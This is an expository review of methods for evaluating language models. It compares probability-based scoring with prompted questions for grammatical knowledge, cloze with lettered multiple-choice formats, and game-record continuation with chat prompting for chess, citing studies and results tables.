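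Some evidence suggests that context affects direct scores. When Chen and Jumelet put a short introduction before each sentence, naming its language in English, the average direct score of the largest post-trained models rose from 78.3% to 80.1%. An introduction in the sentence's own language raised it to 80.6%, with the largest benefits generally in languages with little web text. Direct measurement can therefore also underestimate what a model knows.

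### When asking gives the higher score

Two of the 23 post-trained models, both from the Gemma 4 family, did better when asked than under direct measurement. The larger reversal was in the model with 31 billion parameters:

| Gemma 4 31B | Direct | Direct, after an English introduction | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| Post-trained | 76.1% | 79.8% | 82.3% |

The post-trained model scored 6.2 points higher when asked than when scored directly from its probabilities, and asking did better in both well-documented and rare languages. The gap reversed because the model's direct score had fallen much further below the base model's than its score when asked, which was only two points lower. A one-sentence introduction recovered 3.7 of the 6.2 points. The base model's direct scores were still the highest of all.

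An evaluator who had only the post-trained model, and measured its probabilities in the usual chat format, would therefore have underestimated its grammatical knowledge. But this case does not show that questions reveal knowledge that no probability measurement could find.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found larger reversals in a different area, the use of emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", a natural reply is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR". "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is just as grammatical, but it answers a different question. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 post-trained models with between 600 million and 35 billion parameters.

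Pasternak ran three tests on each pair. The first used the question or background as the user's message and compared the string probabilities of the two sentences as replies. The second used a forced-choice prompt that showed both sentences and asked which was better in context, with the order swapped on a second run. The third used a yes/no prompt that showed one sentence at a time and asked whether it was acceptable. Each prompt had two wordings.

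String probabilities beat chance for every model, and in the smaller models they also beat both the forced-choice and yes/no prompts. In larger models, the forced-choice prompts caught up with string probabilities and sometimes beat them. Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% with one forced-choice wording and 91.7% with the other, well above its string-probability score. Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%, a smaller but still significant lead. Forced choice was significantly better than string probabilities in five of the 34 combinations of model and wording. The yes/no prompts did worse than forced choice in most of the larger models.

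Some pairs were easier than they should have been because some words are more likely to carry emphasis whatever the context. When Pasternak removed the context to check for this, the larger models scored only slightly above chance, so most of their success depended on using the context.

### Emphasis marks that no model has seen

Pasternak suspected that string probabilities gave worse results because chat models seldom put a word in bold or capitals unless the conversation calls for it. Both sentences in a pair are then unlikely replies, which makes comparing their probabilities less reliable. When the two sentences appear in a prompt, the model can compare them even if it would be unlikely to write either.

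If this is right, stranger marks should hurt performance more when it is measured by string probabilities than by the forced choice. The second experiment replaced the familiar marks with ten random sequences of symbols, such as "$:#" before the emphasised word and "#:$" after it. The models had to compare "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday" with a version that marked "yesterday" instead.

String probabilities still beat chance for all 17 models, which suggests that the models' knowledge of emphasis is not tied to familiar marks. But accuracy fell, and it fell further for string probabilities than for the forced choice, even after Pasternak's analysis adjusted for each method's starting scores. Significant wins for the forced choice rose from five to twelve.

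The result supports the idea that improbable text makes direct measurement less reliable, but it doesn't show why. Both sentences contain the same symbols, so the rarity of the symbols should largely cancel out when an evaluator compares them. The remaining difference comes from where the model tends to put an odd mark, which may have little to do with the question. The two sentences also differ in meaning, so the comparison lacks the protection that ordinary minimal pairs provide.

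The yes/no results complicate the explanation too. Those prompts also show the model the sentence instead of requiring the model to produce it, yet models scored near chance on them with the random symbols. The forced choice probably helps partly because the model sees the two sentences side by side. Gemma 4 produced the clearest reversals in both Pasternak's and Chen and Jumelet's work, so that family's post-training may be partly responsible for them.

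### A weaker case from implied meaning

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that asking did better in nearly all conditions of a test of scalar implicature, the inference people draw when a speaker chooses a weaker word over a stronger one. Many listeners who hear "The movie is good" conclude that it is not excellent. Cho built 6,000 items from 60 pairs of words like "good" and "excellent" and gave them to three Flan-T5 and three Qwen2 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

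In the direct measurement, Cho compared the probability of "The movie is not excellent" with that of "The movie is excellent", each following "The movie is good". The extra word "not" in the preferred answer could explain some of the low direct scores.

One of the prompts listed two conclusions and asked for the number of the right one, which in Cho's description is always 1. The Qwen2 models often scored nearly 100% on it without distinguishing word pairs that suggest the inference strongly from pairs that suggest it weakly. A preference for "1" would produce the same pattern. Another prompt avoided this problem by asking about one conclusion at a time. Scores were lower, but models still usually did better when asked than under direct measurement, though some of the smaller Flan-T5 models did slightly worse.

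Cho concludes that neither method is consistently superior. The correlations between the methods were mostly between 0.10 and 0.25, so their results overlapped only partly. "Correct" here means the conclusion people often draw, but they draw it far more readily from some words than from others, so a model that doesn't infer "not hot" from "warm" hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### One ability or two?

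Some of these results can be explained by the view that a model has a single competence, which its probabilities reflect and a question partly obscures. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues take this view, writing that asking "systematically underestimates" models' grammatical competence. It explains why the gap is largest in small models and tends to shrink once a model can follow the question, but not why asking does better than measuring probabilities in some large post-trained models.

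Pasternak proposes that prompts and probabilities may test different things, loosely comparable to comprehension and production in people. A language model both interprets text and generates it, and may use different knowledge for each. On this view, a forced choice tests how well a model interprets sentences, and string probabilities test what it is likely to write. This would fit Song and colleagues' finding that a model's answers match its own probabilities no better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

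Some recent work suggests the same, though none of it settles the question. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) had 14 models both produce and judge language on the same items. In one task, the model had to notice a false assumption in a question, such as one asking the age of the present king of France. On one set of these questions, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in only 2% of its own answers but judged over 30% of answers correctly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern on a task about choosing between words such as "the" and "a", where they always picked the right word but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges.

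Whether a model judged an item correctly often did not predict whether it answered that item correctly, although the link could be very strong with GPT-4o. On one set of false-assumption questions, GPT-4o correctly answered 97.1% of the items it judged correctly and 3.0% of those it misjudged. But Sieker and Zarrieß used prompts to test both judging and answering, so they compared two kinds of request and did not measure string probabilities.

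Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) did measure probabilities in *Production and Perception in LLMs*. They had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then recalculated the probability of every token with different prompts before the poem. Switching from a request to write the poem to a request to rate it changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as switching between two writing requests. Four other models showed the same pattern. The difference was greatest at the start of a poem and shrank as the poem went on.

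That is weak evidence for two kinds of knowledge. Asking for a rating changes which text is likely to come next, so a model with a single store of knowledge would also change its predictions. The experiment also did not test whether the model was better at anything in one role than in the other.

People interpret an ambiguous pronoun differently from how they would continue the sentence themselves. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-trained models show the same difference. Some did, larger ones more often, but the result depended on the prompt. Because this difference between comprehension and production changed with the wording, it is hard to distinguish from ordinary sensitivity to prompts.

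A third way to measure grammatical knowledge is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a sentence's string probability to such a probe brought no consistent improvement. The internal activity apparently already contained most of what the probability could contribute, which casts doubt on giving probabilities a special status as a measure of grammatical knowledge. The result is compatible with a single body of knowledge that probes and probabilities both measure imperfectly, but it doesn't show that models use that knowledge when they answer questions.

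The evidence shows that string probabilities don't always give the better estimate. It doesn't yet require us to assume two separate competences, because the reversals occur where direct measurement has recognisable problems, such as improbable text, an unhelpful chat template or answers of unequal length. These problems are also task demands, but they don't shrink as reliably when models grow.

*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) compared the probability a model assigns to a sentence inserted into a template with the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the sentence is acceptable. The template method had the highest accuracy on a Chinese test, but the question method was less affected by differences in sentence length. The study recommends combining the two methods where possible and using the template alone otherwise.

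## Why do multiple-choice and sentence-completion tests give different scores?

Many tests of what language models know are multiple-choice, and evaluators can score the same question in two ways. In the cloze format, the evaluator measures how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question, and the prompt doesn't have to list the options. In the symbol format, the prompt lists the options with letters and the model has to produce the right letter. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on eight tests and found average gaps of up to 36 percentage points. The cloze format gave higher scores on three tests and the symbol format on the other five.

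### Scoring an answer as a continuation

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both formats with a school science question about which material makes up most of Earth's core: basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the cloze format, the evaluator gives the model the question followed by "Answer:" and records the probability that the next word is "basalt". The evaluator repeats this for the other three materials, and the one with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. In the symbol format, the prompt labels the four materials A to D before "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters.

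Cloze scoring gets harder when answers have different lengths. If an answer a consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ and q is the question, the simplest score is the summed log probability:

sum(a) = ln P(a | q) = ln P(t₁ | q) + ln P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Longer answers tend to score lower, just as longer sentences do. Length normalisation divides the sum by the number of tokens (some evaluators use characters instead):

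per-token(a) = sum(a) / n

Baseline correction subtracts the score the same answer gets without the question, after a neutral text u such as "Answer:":

corrected(a) = ln P(a | q) − ln P(a | u)

The corrected score shows how much the question raises the probability of the answer. In this invented example, the two answers have log probabilities of −10 and −9 after "Answer:" alone:

| Score | First answer (2 tokens) | Second answer (4 tokens) | Winner |
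|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | −6 | −8 | First |
| Per token | −3 | −2 | Second |
| Baseline-corrected | 4 | 1 | First |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row, but its "answer" depends on the formula. This also happens in practice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, scored the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, with all three formulas (accuracies in per cent):

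| Test | Summed | Per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Each formula gives the highest score at least once, and the choice of formula changes the score on OpenBookQA by 25 points. At every model size, the corrected score was the best or tied for best on more than 60% of the 16 question sets.

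### When synonyms compete

Holtzman and colleagues explain the advantage of baseline correction with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model that favours a bath will still give most of the probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that "bathtub" and similar phrases get 60%, "puddle" 0.5% and "whirlpool bath" 0.1%. "Puddle" then scores highest in the cloze comparison, although the model strongly favours a bath.

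Baseline correction helps because "whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase in any context. If its probability without the question is 0.001%, the question makes it 100 times as probable. If "puddle" starts at 0.1%, the question makes it only five times as probable, so "whirlpool bath", the right answer, gets the higher score.

To test this explanation, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, a test of cause and effect in which one item asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. The log probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16, and that of "it was 3:30AM", an equally good reason, was about −20. They then reversed the sentences and measured the log probability of "the bar closed" after each reason. It was about −12 for both 3 AM and 3:30AM, because the scored words were now the same and synonyms could not compete for probability.

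The results for the whole test are less convincing than this example. Reversing the sentences improved the summed scores for only four of the eight models, and the largest GPT-3's score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. If competition among synonyms were the main problem, reversing the sentences should have helped the other models too. The reversed sentences may have been less natural, which would hide some of the benefit.

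Baseline correction can also remove useful information. HellaSwag's wrong endings came from GPT-2, and many sound odd even without the passage. The largest GPT-3 picked the right ending 43.5% of the time without seeing the passage, compared with 25% for guessing. Because this oddness is a clue, a high cloze score on HellaSwag partly reflects an ability to recognise normal English. Correction removes the clue, which probably explains the low corrected score.

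### Matching letters to answers

In the symbol format, every answer is a single letter, so synonyms and length no longer matter. The model can also compare the options. But it has to connect each option to its letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call this skill symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. GPT-3 was poor at it. It chose A when the options were pizza, a lollipop and French beans, in that order, and chose A again when the researchers put French beans first and pizza last.

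Robinson and colleagues measured symbol binding by giving a model the same question with its options in every possible order. The score is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a model that chose the answer "pizza" in 18 of them would score 75%, whether or not pizza was correct. A model that always chose the letter A would score 25%.

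GPT-3 scored about half as high as two models that OpenAI had made by training it further: InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions, and Codex, which learned from computer code. The better binders also did much better with letters. This table gives the best cloze score under any of the three formulas, followed by the symbol score (in per cent):

| Test | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
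| OpenBookQA | 57.4 / 41.4 | 58.4 / 77.4 | 65.6 / 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 76.4 / 70.8 | 82.4 / 97.6 | 84.0 / 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 / 50.2 | 66.8 / 89.6 | 67.0 / 89.2 |

Cloze scoring alone would have greatly underestimated InstructGPT and Codex, and letter scoring alone would have underestimated GPT-3. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches models to bind letters to answers because programs constantly use labels to refer to other things. That cannot be the whole explanation, since CodeParrot, a much smaller model trained on code, did little better than chance.

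They also tested how much cloze scores depend on how the answers look. They randomly changed letters in the answers to upper or lower case, which makes an answer improbable as text but doesn't make it wrong. Codex's cloze scores fell by an average of 12.4 points, while its symbol scores fell by only 1.3.

A model can choose the right option and still give the wrong letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) isolates the step of matching an option to its letter by using questions that contain their own answers, such as one that states that corn is yellow and then asks for its colour. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for this step inside two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. Probes applied just after the last option could predict which position in the list the model would choose. When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in order,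 these probes still predicted the position but not the letter. Probes could predict the letter only later, close to where the model had to answer.

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) found in *Listening to the Wise Few* that a failure at this late stage can hide much of what a model knows. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Using a small set of questions with known answers, they found the head that best singled out the correct option, then used that head alone to answer new questions. On HellaSwag, its answers scored up to 27.4 points higher than the model's own. Although that was the largest gain among 24 models, it shows that a symbol score near chance is poor evidence that a model doesn't know the answers.

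### The same eight tests in both formats

Lee and colleagues made the broadest comparison of the two formats. They tested 22 base and post-trained models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen 3 families, with 600 million to 24 billion parameters, and divided cloze scores by the number of tokens. The first three columns of figures give their averages without worked examples. The last column, calculated from their results for individual models, shows the difference after ten examples:

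| Test | Symbol (%) | Cloze (%) | Symbol minus cloze | The same, with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | +26.5 | +9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.8 | 41.5 | +36.3 | +24.8 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 63.6 | 40.1 | +23.5 | +17.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | +29.6 | +30.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | +29.7 | +3.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | −36.4 | −7.8 |
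| PIQA (physical common sense) | 60.3 | 78.0 | −17.8 | −0.3 |
| WinoGrande (choosing which noun fits a gap) | 58.1 | 65.6 | −7.5 | −4.3 |

Averaged over the eight tests, the models scored 65.8% in the symbol format and 55.3% in the cloze format. Using the better format for each test gives an average of 73.5%, almost eight points higher than the symbol format alone and 18 points higher than cloze alone.

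Lee and colleagues attribute the split to the type of task. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande involve completing a text, as models do in pretraining, while the other tests consist of questions whose options a model may need to compare. The results with examples suggest that the prompts also mattered. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 29.2% on HellaSwag with letters and no examples, but 84.5% with a single example, well above its cloze score of 76.4%. One example couldn't have taught the model how everyday events unfold, but it did show the model that it should reply with a letter. The original prompt contained only an unfinished passage, four lettered endings and the word "Completion:", whereas Gu and colleagues' version of the test includes the instruction "Choose the best continuation:".

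The cloze prompts had a similar weakness, because on the question tests Lee and colleagues put each answer directly after the question mark, without "Answer:" in between. Adding one example to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B-Base's cloze score on CommonsenseQA from 31.1% to 70.8%. With ten examples, the average difference between the two formats nearly disappeared on CommonsenseQA and PIQA, and on HellaSwag eight of the 22 models did better answering with letters than with cloze prompts.

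Examples did not help every model. Llama 3.2 1B scored about 25% on HellaSwag when answering by letter, which is what guessing would give, both without examples and with ten. Its cloze score stayed around 63%, so it apparently couldn't use the letters at all. The gap on OpenBookQA also remained when examples were added. Part of that gap may come from dividing by length, since baseline correction gave GPT-3 another 14 points on the same test.

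Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question. One version learned from people's labels, which were cloze when an answer would grammatically complete the text as a coherent statement and letters otherwise. This classifier lowered the average score on each of the eight tests, by as much as 17 points on OpenBookQA, compared with using the better format for the whole test.

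Another version of the classifier learned from the models' own results. If a model answered a training question correctly in only one format, and that format also gave the correct answer a higher probability, the question was labeled with that format. If the model answered correctly in both, the label was the format in which the correct answer had a clearly larger lead. This classifier gained an average of 5.7 points over the better single format on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. It lost 1.2 points on MMLU and gained less than one point on the other benchmarks.

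These gains may come from leaked answers rather than hidden ability. Lee and colleagues describe the classifier's input as the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If that means the correct answer, the classifier could exploit a model that always chooses the same letter. Llama 3.2 1B's score of 25.1% on HellaSwag in the symbol format suggests that the model did so almost every time. The classifier could send the questions for which that letter was correct to the symbol format and the rest to the cloze format, where the model was right 62.7% of the time. The resulting score would be 25.1% + 74.9% × 0.627, or 72.1%, compared with a reported 71.8%. The same calculation for PIQA gives 88.1%, compared with a reported 88.4%. Leaked answers could therefore explain nearly all of this model's improvement on both tests.

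### Which format is closer to training?

Models scored lower with the cloze (sentence-completion) format than with multiple choice on five of Lee and colleagues' eight tests, even though about half the models were base models. Similarity to pretraining text alone doesn't explain this result, because it should usually lead to higher scores with the cloze format.

Some questions work poorly in the sentence-completion (cloze) format because the prompt leaves out the answer options. One OpenBookQA item asks which of these things is harmed by poison: a tree, a robot, a house or a car. Without the options, thousands of other living things would be as good a continuation as "a tree". "None of the above" suits the format even less, because whether it is correct depends entirely on the missing options.

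The type of task does not determine which format gives the higher score either. StoryCloze is about completing a story, yet Codex scored 13 points higher on it when answering by letter. Comparing the two endings apparently helped Codex more than seeing each one directly after the story.

The symbol format may also be more familiar from pretraining than it seems. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, web pages made up 76% of the tokens in those models' pretraining mix and academic documents another 14%. These sources surely include quizzes and exam papers with lettered options, although how many is unclear. Gu and colleagues tracked an earlier model from the same institute, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. Its symbol score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its cloze score, which levelled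 off. The model therefore learned to use the letters during pretraining.

Developers can also teach the format deliberately. *Olmo 3* describes keeping question-and-answer pairs and chat examples out of the main pretraining stage and adding them in later stages, before the base model is finished. A "base model" may therefore have practised answering questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have raised the concern that models train on the kind of task used to test them. A model can practise on lettered questions without seeing any from the test, so this is different from leaking the test's answers. But it can still make comparisons misleading, because if two models know the same amount, the one with more practice will score higher.

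A format can therefore be close to a model's training by resembling either ordinary prose or tests the model has practised on. The cloze format is usually closer for a small model with little practice. For a larger or more heavily trained model, the symbol format may be just as close, and it has the advantage of showing all the options.

### A standard that allows both formats

Evaluators have often published scores from both formats without making clear which one they used. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 60.2% on ARC-Challenge on one public leaderboard and 78.6% in its developer's documentation. Both used 25 worked examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze format and the developer had the model choose among lettered answers. Gu and colleagues designed the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard (OLMES) to prevent such confusion. It fixes the prompts, five worked examples per test and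 the cloze scoring formula, and it requires evaluators to run every model in both formats and report the better score.

Gu and colleagues based this rule on 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance in the cloze format, so evaluators could rank them only by their cloze scores. The strongest model, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format, so using either format alone would have misjudged models at one end of the range.

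OLMES prescribes baseline correction for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, where correct answers are often unusual phrases. For most other tests, it divides each answer's score by the answer's number of characters. WinoGrande needs neither, because the evaluator puts each noun into the gap and scores the remaining words, which are the same both times. For most models and tests, the prescribed formula came within about one point of the best-scoring one.

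The institute's later practice has partly moved away from running both formats. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) still reports the better of the two, but *Olmo 3* assigns a fixed format to each test in its main suite. ARC, CommonsenseQA and PIQA use letters, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande use continuations. For small experimental models, *Olmo 3* introduces a measure that involves no choice between options:

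bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

A lower value means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The measure can therefore show progress in a model that still gets nearly every question wrong. But it leaves out the wrong answers, so a model can improve on it just by getting better at predicting the general style of answers.

Evaluators of small models still disagree about which format to use. *OPEN-1B* (2026) follows the OLMES rule for most tests but uses only letters for MMLU, to save computation. It reports 26.9% for OLMo 2 1B, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. *Byte Language Models* (2026) instead scores answers as continuations, and a conventional model of about the same size reaches 34.0% on MMLU. The two models were trained differently, so the difference can't be attributed to format alone. Still, the score with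 letters is almost no evidence of what OLMo 2 1B knows.

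## Which abilities appear when a task is written as a document to continue?

Longer tasks than grammar tests and quizzes can also be written as documents to continue, and chess is the best-studied example. In September 2023, people discovered that an OpenAI model could play a respectable game if they gave it a record of the moves so far to continue. GPT-4, which was more capable in most other ways, kept making illegal moves when people played against it in a chat.

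### A game record as a prompt

Chess players usually save games in Portable Game Notation, or PGN. A PGN record starts with a header that gives the event, the players' names and ratings, and the result, followed by the moves. For example, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" means that each player moved a pawn (to e4 and e5) and then a knight (to f3 and c6). Capital letters stand for pieces (pawns have none), "x" for a capture and "#" for checkmate. The record never shows the board, so anyone continuing it has to work out from the moves where every piece is. The web contains a great many of these records, and predicting the next move in one is ordinary next-token prediction.

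Slatton (2023), a programmer, first tried to get GPT-4 to play chess by describing the board and asking it to reason step by step, and it lost badly. Slatton then gave a PGN record styled as a grandmaster game to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a new model that only completed text. This model beat the chess program Stockfish at a level rated about 1700 and lost respectably at the next level, rated about 2000. Slatton estimated its strength at around 1800. Another user, replying to him, recommended staying close to a plain list of moves instead of describing the board.

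These numbers are Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated R who faces an opponent rated Q should score, on average:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

A player rated 1800 should score about 0.91 points per game against one rated 1400, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, tested the claim on 878 games with four OpenAI models. The completion model had a chess rating of about 1750, give or take 50. Only 0.3% of its moves against Stockfish were illegal, but they spoiled 16% of its games. In 49 of these 70 games, the illegal "move" was "1-0", the notation for a win by White, and in nearly all of the 49 the model was playing Black and losing. Game records often end this way because players resign. Only eight of the 70 games contained a move that was impossible on the board.

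When GPT-4 played Stockfish in a chat, it spoiled 32% of its games, almost always by making an illegal move, and Acher rated it at about 1300. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo spoiled 28 of 30. Acher called this solid evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at chess, but the prompts also differed. The completion model received a single game record with a header, while the chat models received each move as a separate message. Acher had first tried giving the chat models the game record, but they tended to reply with explanations instead of moves.

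The document format is not enough by itself. Acher's fourth model, text-davinci-003, was also a completion model, and it made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was not a base model, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, though not to chat. Its success is therefore evidence that the document format helps, but little evidence about whether base models play better than post-trained ones.

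### Continuing a game is different from trying to win it

Carlini (2023) points out in *Playing chess with large language models* that the model continues a game record with likely moves, which are usually good because most published games are good. One exception is a joke opening called the Bongcloud, in which White makes the terrible choice of bringing out the king on the second move. The best reply is to play sensibly, but the model brought out its own king, probably because people who play the Bongcloud are seldom serious and their opponents often copy them.

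Carlini then tested the model on chess puzzles from real games. For each puzzle, the model received either the actual moves that had led to the position or a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same position. It solved only about half as many puzzles after the absurd moves. A conventional chess program would choose the same move in both cases. The model may have inferred that the players were weak and continued with weak moves, or it may have lost track of the pieces, but the test doesn't show which.

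A document format can therefore also hide ability if the document looks like a bad player's work. The header seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Acher replaced the world-championship header with one for an ordinary tournament, lowered both players' ratings, and found no significant change in the model's strength.

### What fine-tuning did and did not fix

An evaluator who suspects that a prompt fails to bring out an ability can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. The choice of format would hardly matter if fine-tuning always brought out the full ability. In *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, Chapman (2024) tested whether it does, using gpt-3.5-turbo.

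Chapman took about 6,800 chess games, most of them between people on Lichess. He stopped each game at a random point and had the model choose the next move. The prompt either gave the whole game so far in a single message or gave each move as a separate message, with the user and the model taking turns. He measured how often the model's move was illegal. For legal moves, he measured regret, which is how much worse the position became than if Stockfish had moved.

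Among the prompts that almost always produced something in the form of a chess move, the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst just over 25%. Given a PGN record, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. These differences compound over a game. If every move carried the same independent risk, a player with a 5% error rate would have about a 13% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row, while a player with a 0.25% error rate would have about a 90% chance.

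Small changes to the single-message prompts could have large and sometimes puzzling effects. A closing reminder to reply with only a move helped a lot. Telling the model to play at a rating of 2000 made very little difference. Adding three sample moves to show the right notation hurt performance badly, perhaps because one of them, "aRxd3#", isn't valid notation.

Chapman then fine-tuned the model separately on each prompt, using the best of several moves it had generated. The differences among the single-message prompts mostly disappeared, and the five resulting models often chose the same moves. The models trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves. They also agreed with the single-message models less often than the single-message prompts had agreed with one another before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore left two clusters of performance, one for each layout. No fine-tuned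 model made legal moves as reliably as the completion model.

The result is much weaker for the quality of play. Chapman could not confidently distinguish the regret of the best chat prompts from that of the completion model, even before fine-tuning. The comparison left out every position in which any compared model had made an illegal move, and those were probably the hardest. It therefore shows that the chat model could choose moves about as well as the completion model in easier positions, but not that the two were equally strong. The completion model was also given a grandmaster header that showed its own side winning, which no chat prompt included.

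Commenters objected to the broad conclusion in the title. Chapman had not reported how many examples the fine-tuning used, how many moves the model generated for each position or how the training settings were chosen, and a poor choice of any of these can make fine-tuning fail. Results can also vary between training runs. OpenAI probably adjusts only a small set of added weights when customers fine-tune its models, which may be too small a change to teach an unfamiliar layout. One commenter expected that a moderate amount of extra data would close the gap. Another thought that, with enough effort on both, fine-tuning might still bring out more ability than prompting, even if a single attempt proves little.

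These objections are fair, and the experiment covered only one model and one game. It still shows that ordinary fine-tuning in an awkward format can leave a model performing well below what it achieves in a better one. An evaluator who has fine-tuned in only one format should not treat the result as the model's limit.

### Is it the format or the training data?

A year later, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight matched 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to a 2024 LessWrong discussion of the test, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played far better than all the others. Other developers' base models played about as badly as their chat versions, so chat training could not be the whole explanation. Dynomight suggested several other explanations, including that OpenAI had trained on more chess games.

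Dynomight's set-up may have been unfair to the base models. A participant in the discussion noted that these models received an instruction to play chess rather than a plain game record to continue. A space at the end of the prompt also made the open models play much worse. Their tokens usually include the space before a word, so a stray space leaves them with an unusual sequence to continue.

In a second round of tests, Dynomight greatly improved the chess play of the chat model GPT-4o. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, writes that the two most helpful changes were giving the model three examples of a game position with a valid reply, and having it repeat the entire list of moves before adding its own. With these changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

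Repeating the moves turns the end of the model's reply into a game record, so the model can again produce the next move by continuing the record. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis in chess, because only the text changed and the weights stayed the same. An earlier, informal comparison with the chat version of GPT-3.5 also supported the hypothesis. In ordinary conversation, the model could no longer find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. When every message contained the full record of the game, it usually managed 20 to 30 legal moves.

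The chess ability may come from the training data. Willison cites a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, limited to games by players rated 1800 or higher. At the time, no other company's model had played chess well. A model trained on many strong games in one notation should be good at continuing games in that notation, but its skill may not carry over to others. OpenAI has not published the equivalent details for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though its playing strength is consistent with similar data.

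Training data cannot explain everything, because GPT-4 was trained on these games and still played badly in a chat. Slatton recalls that Boris Power, an OpenAI employee, had rated GPT-4 at about 1800, which would make sense if he was describing the model before its chat training. Most plausibly, strong games in the training data gave OpenAI's models the skill, and the format determined how much of it people saw.

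The familiarity of a chess position also affects how often models make illegal moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) sorted positions by how closely they resembled those likely to be in the models' training data. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all made the fewest illegal moves in the most familiar positions and the most in the least familiar ones. Overall, GPT-3.5 made an illegal move in 74.7% of positions, GPT-4o in 41.5% and GPT-5 in 33.8%.

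### How well do current models play?

The best current models have overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but they do it by reasoning at length before each move. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a hobbyist's website, estimates ratings from games against other models and chess programs. This selection includes a program that moves at random:

| Player | Rating | Games | Legal on first attempt |
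|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high reasoning) | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 645 | 68 | 97.5% |
| Random moves | 400 | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 103 | 20 | 93.1% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | −500 | 299 | 47.8% |

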